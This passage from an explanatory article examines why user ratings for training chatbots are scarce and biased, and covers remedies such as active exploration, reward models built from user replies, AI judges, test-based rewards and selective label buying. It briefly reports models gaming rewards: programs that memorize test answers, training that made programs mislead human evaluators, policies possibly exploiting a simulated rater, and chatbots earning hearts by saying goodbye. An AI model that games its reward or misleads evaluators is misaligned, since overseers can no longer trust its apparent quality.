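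The number of ratings needed also depends on which answers the raters compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 simulated ratings to match the results of 200,000, partly by asking about answers on which the reward model was uncertain.

### When chance hides a real change

Scarce ratings make a model harder to test as well as to train. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.11%, a gain of 10%. If the developer tests each version on 100,000 answers, the old one should get about 100 hearts and the new one about 110. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(100 + 110), or 14.5, which is more than the expected difference of 10. In about one test in four, the better version would get fewer hearts.

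The number of answers needed for a reliable test is roughly

answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the result is 7.84 × 0.0021 / 0.0001², or about 1.65 million answers per version. A gain of 5% would take about 6.4 million.

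| Answers per version | Expected hearts, old and new | Chance of detecting the 10% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 and 110 | 10% |
| 500,000 | 500 and 550 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 and 1,100 | 59% |
| 1,650,000 | 1,650 and 1,815 | 80% |
| 3,000,000 | 3,000 and 3,300 | 97% |

Even Meta's test was fairly small. Han and colleagues measured the moderate variant's 9.7% gain on about a million prompts per version and report a p-value of 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 3.4% of the time. In a test of that size, a difference must reach about 9% to be significant. If the true gain were 5%, it would be significant only when chance inflated the measured gain to nearly twice that. Significant results from small tests therefore tend to overstate the true effect.

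A decline is just as easy to miss. A test with 100,000 answers per version will detect a 10% fall in the rate of hearts only about 11% of the time. If five releases in a row each lose 10%, and the developer compares each with the one before in a new test of this size, there is about a 60% chance that none of the five tests shows a significant decline, although the rate of hearts has fallen by 41%. Comparing the fifth release with the original would give about 59 hearts against 100, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

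### What silence means

A user who doesn't rate an answer may have been satisfied, annoyed, or in a hurry. The ratings that do arrive can't show which, because they depend on both how many users were satisfied and how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings.

Suppose 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. If every thumb reflects what the user thought, then

satisfied users / dissatisfied users = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × κ

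where κ (kappa) is the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. All three of these explanations fit the counts exactly:

| κ | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 24% | 83% |

With a hundred times as many answers, the ratio of thumbs would still be 1 to 2. The developer couldn't tell which row is right, because there are three unknowns (the share of satisfied users and the two response rates) and only two counts.

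Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this problem with 10,232 answers from 18 topics. They counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and 62% met that standard. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate an answer as satisfied users, depending on the topic, and only 26% of the ratings were positive.

A standard correction, weighting each topic by its share of traffic, raised the estimate to only 36%, because dissatisfied users were still overrepresented within each topic. The team repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the corrected estimate's 95% interval, typically about 6 points wide, never contained the true value.

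The estimate improved to 55% when Morandi and Viswanathan added assumptions about how often satisfied users rate and how much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate (κ). The new intervals contained the true value all 50 times, but they were typically 40 points wide. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get both quantities from their feedback data. That seems wrong for κ, because a company can count thumbs-down ratings but not the dissatisfied users who didn't rate. The assumed values also happened to fit the simulation fairly well. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the method missed by 12.5 points, while the uncorrected average missed by 2.5.

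People sometimes write back because a chatbot has asked them something irrelevant, so counting a reply as approval can reward the chatbot for going off topic. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), annotators preferred a chatbot trained to draw long replies over the baseline by 12 points, but the versions trained on replies and reply length went off topic slightly more often.

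### Who rates, and whether others agree

There is little evidence on raters, and it varies a lot between products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding chatbot inside Google. Over nine weeks, these developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two people. By the formula above, detecting a 10% change in a signal with this rate would take about 270,000 turns per version, more than seven times the total in the study.

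*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports much higher rates for a public chatbot that Meta advertised to attract testers. Users of the chatbot's smaller version liked 3.4% of turns and disliked 3.2%. Complaints don't always outnumber likes, so a developer can't assume that κ is well above 1. People who answer an advertisement to try a chatbot may be more willing to rate it than people with work to finish.

Asking for a rating at the end of a conversation doesn't always get one either. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon Echo owners talked to experimental chatbots, users rated fewer than half of the conversations. According to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), those ratings did not correlate with the praise and complaints users voiced during the conversation, so the two may measure different things.

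The BlenderBot team also compared users' ratings with crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. This is close to the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's trained labelers, so users don't seem unusually careless. These figures don't show who was right when the two groups disagreed. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

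### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies randomly from one rating to the next, caused by, for example, a slip of the finger or a passing mood. Collecting more ratings reduces its effect. If a quarter of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were flipped at random, the measured difference between two answers would shrink by half, and the developer would need about four times as many ratings to detect it.

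Bias is error that the ratings share, so it doesn't average out. For an estimate based on n ratings,

typical error = √( bias² + variance / n )

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose 60% of all users are satisfied, but only 45% of those who choose to rate are. The table compares their ratings with verdicts from users picked at random, assuming that everyone picked responds.

| Number of ratings | Typical error, volunteers | Typical error, random users |
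|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 15 points | 0.2 points |

Eleven randomly chosen users would give a slightly better estimate than a million volunteers.

A reward model learns the same bias. Suppose 10% of users like answers full of emoji and the other 90% prefer plain ones, but the emoji fans rate 20 times as often, so they supply 69% of the ratings. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly gives emoji the higher score, and at β = 0.5 the trained policy produces the emoji version 83% of the time. Collecting ten times as many ratings with the same mix of raters would only make the 69% estimate more precise.

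Bias does less harm when a developer compares two versions of a model, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. Randomly assigning users to the versions makes the groups similar, but they may still react to different things. For example, the chatbots that Meta trained to earn heart reactions could get more of them just by saying goodbye more often.

A developer can estimate noise by training two reward models on separate halves of the ratings and measuring how often they disagree. This test won't detect bias, because both halves come from the same self-selected people, so both reward models will make the same mistake. To detect bias, the developer needs ratings for a random sample of answers, including those no user chose to rate.

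## Ways of making up for missing ratings

A developer who can't collect enough ratings can choose more carefully which answers people rate, infer ratings from what users write next, have a language model rate answers, or check answers against tests and known solutions. Each of these methods can provide judgments of new answers, unlike reweighting old comparisons. Each can also bring back some of the drift that human ratings are meant to correct.

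### Choosing which answers to rate

Many comparisons teach a reward model very little. If one answer is obviously better, the reward model can already predict the choice, and if both answers make the same point, the choice is nearly random. Ratings are most useful for pairs where raters have a clear preference that the reward model can't yet predict.

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, built an algorithm that looks for such pairs. It works through the prompts in batches of 64:

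1. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict how likely the rater is to prefer one answer to the other.
3. The pair on which the 100 predictions differ most goes to the rater.
4. The rater's 64 choices update the reward model and the small networks.
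5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores, and the new policy answers the next batch.

The 100 networks start from different random weights, and each has a random component that training never changes. Training makes their predictions similar on the kinds of answers that the rater has compared, but their predictions still differ on unfamiliar ones. When half of the networks give an answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance of their predictions is 0.16. When all of them predict 50%, which means that raters are split, the variance is zero, so the algorithm skips the pair.

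One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy's training signal for answer A, when paired with answer B, is

signal = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. Without ε, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With an invented ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse, and adding ε prevented this. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that lowering an answer's probability moves that probability to other answers, which may be no better, and ε makes training rely less on this.

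The algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance that otherwise took 200,000, measured by how often the trained policy beat the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of this reduction, since a version that updated just as often but picked its pairs at random also did much better than offline training.

The choices were made not by people but by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same model judged the final results, so if the policy learned to exploit a weakness in this simulated rater, the exploit would count as an improvement.

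Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would achieve what offline training would need a billion to achieve. They extrapolated this from curves with two adjustable parameters. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the available data.

Using the method with people would also require very fast raters. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and training has to wait for the ratings in every round. If ratings arrived weekly, as in the annotation contract Lambert describes, the process would take six years. The method is better suited to raters on call or to a live product with many users.

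Gains are smaller in a more ordinary setup with three large rounds of comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a training bonus for answers unlike those already compared. A reward model again chose the preferred answers. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of general helpfulness, the model scored 41.6%, against 36.1% for online DPO without a bonus and 40.1% for the best earlier bonus. On prompts like those used in training, doubling the strength of the bonus lowered the win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as with no bonus.

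The experiment also shows a hint of quality drift. Over the three rounds, ordinary online DPO raised the win rate on prompts like those used in training from 62.4% to 72.5%, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.4% to 31.2%, a drop larger than the reported margin of about 0.7 points. The new bonus avoided this drop but left accuracy almost unchanged at 32.5%, so better exploration doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

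Some methods of exploration waste ratings. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a toy problem with no prompts and three possible answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. An existing method favors answers whose reward relative to a fixed baseline, here A, is most uncertain. It therefore samples B and C, and the rater compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy is still far from the best one after 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy instead.

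Asghari and colleagues' algorithm measures uncertainty about each pair directly, which should help it avoid this problem. But disagreement between networks can reveal only mistakes they don't share, and all 100 networks use the same underlying language model and learn from the same ratings. If they all overrate apologies, they will all predict that the apologetic answer wins, and nothing will prompt the algorithm to send the pair to a rater. A developer can guard against this by also having people rate some randomly chosen pairs. Random pairs also represent overall quality more fairly than pairs chosen for being hard to predict.

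### Reading the user's next message

A user who never rates an answer may still reply that it was wrong. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such replies. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

Most replies contain no verdict on the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Peng and colleagues checked some of the neutral replies themselves and found that about 86% of those were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

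For training, they sorted replies into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The classifier had to label a reply neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. They reclassified about 12,000 neutral replies as positive because the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns, then discarded the remaining neutral replies. This left 186,000 examples at four levels, numbered 1 to 4.

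The reward model estimates the chance that an answer's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. This number has a meaning by itself, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, so it can be compared across prompts.

How the 8-billion-parameter version compares with conventional reward models depends on the test, though Peng and colleagues describe it as comparable or superior. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Training on users' complaints about long, wrong answers may have made it less sensitive to style.

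Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. The model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, with the largest gains on tests of open-ended answers. Offline DPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6%. They attribute the difference to the policy moving away from the fixed answers used in offline training. The number of answers may also have mattered, because the online version chose the best and worst of eight answers and the offline version chose from four.

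Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less successful with replies from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. They first trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO, treating answers that drew positive replies as good and those that drew negative replies as bad. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data. Mistral improved a lot with the WildChat data but not much with the LMSYS data.

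Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. With the WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. A complaint often adds a requirement. If someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis, training on the revised chart teaches the model to guess what users left out. They suggest this may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

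The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues trained offline, on fixed answers from old conversations, and Peng and colleagues also gained almost nothing from offline training. Peng and colleagues made their large gains by using replies to build a reward model that could score the current policy's answers.

The quality of the labels probably also mattered. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their classifier. On fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Peng and colleagues used a different classifier and discarded the unclear cases. They also started from a newer model. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations.

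Researchers don't agree on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues counted 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat conversations as feedback because their definition included rephrased requests and requests for more detail. Peng and colleagues' classifier probably labeled many such messages neutral.

Judging whether a user was satisfied is harder still. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had three annotators read 149 messages from WildChat, each with the user's next message, and label the user's reaction as good, bad or unknown. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.20, which is very low. Liu and colleagues reached 0.74 when they labeled messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.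 But they could read the whole conversation, while the OpenAI annotators couldn't see the chatbot's answer. It is also easier to recognize a complaint than to infer how someone feels.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared their automated classifier with about 60,000 thumbs ratings from users. The classifier labeled the next message good 9.5 times as often as bad after a thumbs-up, but chose the two labels about equally often after a thumbs-down. It therefore detects some satisfaction but is poor at detecting unhappy users, whose feedback a developer most needs.

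Learning from replies can also make a model less safe. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising answers to requests that the chatbot should have refused. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for unjustified complaints about refusals, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred a justified refusal only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with it. Filtering can't make up for errors that users haven't noticed, because they don't complain about them.

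### AI feedback

With AI feedback, a developer gives a language model the prompt, one or more answers and some grading instructions, then trains on its ratings as if they came from people. These ratings are cheap enough to collect for every answer, but they are good enough only for some questions.

Chatterji and colleagues' validation data show how much this varies. The table gives Cohen's kappa between two people, and between a GPT-5 model and the label most of the people chose.

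| Question about the message | Two people | Model and most common human label |
|---|---|---|
| Is it related to work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Is the user asking, doing or expressing? | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| What is the topic? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Was the user satisfied? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The comparison is slightly biased in the model's favor, because the most common label is less noisy than one person's. Even so, the model did well on questions where people largely agree and badly on the one where they don't. An AI judge can apply a clear standard to many answers, but people have to agree on that standard first.

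These tasks were classification, and choosing between answers seems harder. On a set of real human preferences that Peng and colleagues used, ten reward models picked the answer people had preferred 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human choices are noisy, so no judge could reach 100%. AI judges are better at checking facts. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was more accurate overall than their human raters, though less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

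An AI judge may also lack information that the user has. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare chatbots' original answers in LMSYS with the answers they gave after a complaint. The reward model scored the later answer higher 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but 25% of the time when its input included only the original request. Training on the judgments made without the complaint would move the policy away from what these users had asked for.

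The most serious problem is that the judge and the policy may make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy gets 20% of its answers wrong and the judge approves 10% of wrong answers, whatever the reason for the error. Then 2% of all answers are both wrong and approved. If half of the policy's errors come from false information that the judge also learned, the judge approves all of those and 10% of the others, so the share rises to 11%. Adding more judges that learned the same false information wouldn't lower it much. Training on the judge's ratings then makes the approved errors more common.

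This is most likely when a model judges its own answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) studies a common version for mathematics, in which a model solves each problem several times and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. This works when the most frequent answer is right. If the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30%, training rewards the wrong answer and makes it more frequent.

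The accuracy of three Qwen 3 models rose at first and then fell sharply. The majority answers, which served as training labels, had been getting less accurate before the fall. When Wang and colleagues removed the problems whose majority answers were wrong, training remained stable. This is evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, but a developer can't remove them without knowing the correct answers.

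A separate AI judge should share fewer errors with the policy, especially if a different company trained it on different data. It can still have its own biases, such as the tendency to favor agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found under some grading rules. To detect these biases, a developer needs people to rate a sample of the same answers.

### Tests and known answers

For some tasks, a program can rate the model's output instead of a person. It can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, run code on test cases, or check that a summary stays under 100 words. Developers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. Fatigue and a confident tone can affect a human rater's scores, but they don't affect the result of a correct check.

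Zhang and colleagues used tests in place of a rater to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The model wrote two programs for each problem, and the one that passed more tests counted as preferred. On new problems of medium difficulty, the share it solved on the first try rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with online DPO, and to 18.8% when they added their exploration bonus. On hard problems, the best result was only 9.7%, up from 6.9%. A model can't learn much from tests on problems where neither of its programs works better.

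Checks like these cover only part of what people want. No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether a café owner should sign a lease. A developer can combine checkable rewards with human ratings, but must then rely on the ratings for every judgment the checks leave out.

Even a checkable reward is a proxy for quality. A program that memorizes the answers to nine out of ten test cases scores higher than one that attempts a general solution and passes eight. In the APPS experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on each problem's two easiest tests produced programs that misled human evaluators more often without being correct more often. A math model can likewise reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The reward is only as good as the tests, which people usually have to write or at least check.

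### Buying a few true labels

Correct answers can be expensive to obtain. Wang and colleagues studied how well a developer could do with correct answers to only one problem in five and majority answers for some of the rest.

The value of a label depends on how much it would change training. Suppose a model solves a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Majority voting rewards the answer 12. If 12 is correct, the true label changes nothing. If 15 is correct, the true label would reverse the reward for seven of the eight attempts. If the correct answer is 20, the true label stops the model from learning 12, but there is no correct attempt to reward instead.

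To put a number on this, Wang and colleagues first standardize the rewards within each group of attempts by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Then

value of a label = √( sum over attempts of (signal with true label − signal with majority label)² )

In the example, the value is 5.3 if the answer is 15, 2.8 if it is 20, and 0 if it is 12. So the best problems to label are those the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

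The developer can't calculate a label's value before buying it, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. Their inputs include the model's internal activations, the length of its attempts and how its answers are split. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the model trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right. The second estimates the value of a label for each remaining problem. The developer buys labels for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the rest. The purchased labels also train the classifiers.

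The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems, for Qwen 3 models of three sizes.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

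Buying labels for a random 20% of the problems wasted money, because wrong majority answers on the other 80% still harmed the models. With the same number of labels, CARE came within about a point of full labeling for the smallest and largest models and within four points for the middle one. For the smallest model, labeling 40% of the problems was enough to match full labeling.

Much of the benefit comes from discarding bad labels. The competing methods did better when Wang and colleagues dropped the majority answers and trained them only on the problems with purchased labels. CARE even beat a method that used the true answers to find the most valuable problems, because that method kept all the remaining majority answers, right or wrong. A developer with a small budget should therefore readily discard doubtful labels, as well as choose carefully which ones to buy.

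The results probably overstate CARE's performance somewhat, since the team used a public dataset in which every problem already had an answer. Real annotators would sometimes get hard problems wrong, and CARE is likely to send them hard problems. CARE could also miss a problem on which the model is consistently wrong if the first classifier treats consistent answers as correct. And if CARE keeps dropping problems of one type, the model isn't trained on them.

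### What people still have to supply

None of these remedies removes the need for people, but each changes the work they do.

| Remedy | What it still needs from people | Drift it can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to rate | Quick, reliable choices on hard pairs, and ratings of some random pairs | Errors that all the uncertainty estimates share |
| Reading users' replies | Real conversations, and checks on how a classifier interprets them | Fewer justified refusals, and errors that users don't notice |
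| AI feedback | Clear grading instructions, and human ratings of a sample to test the judge | Errors and preferences that the judge passes on to the policy |
| Checkable rewards | Correct answers and thorough tests, at least for the problems where the model is confidently wrong | Answers that pass weak tests, and neglect of qualities that no program checks |
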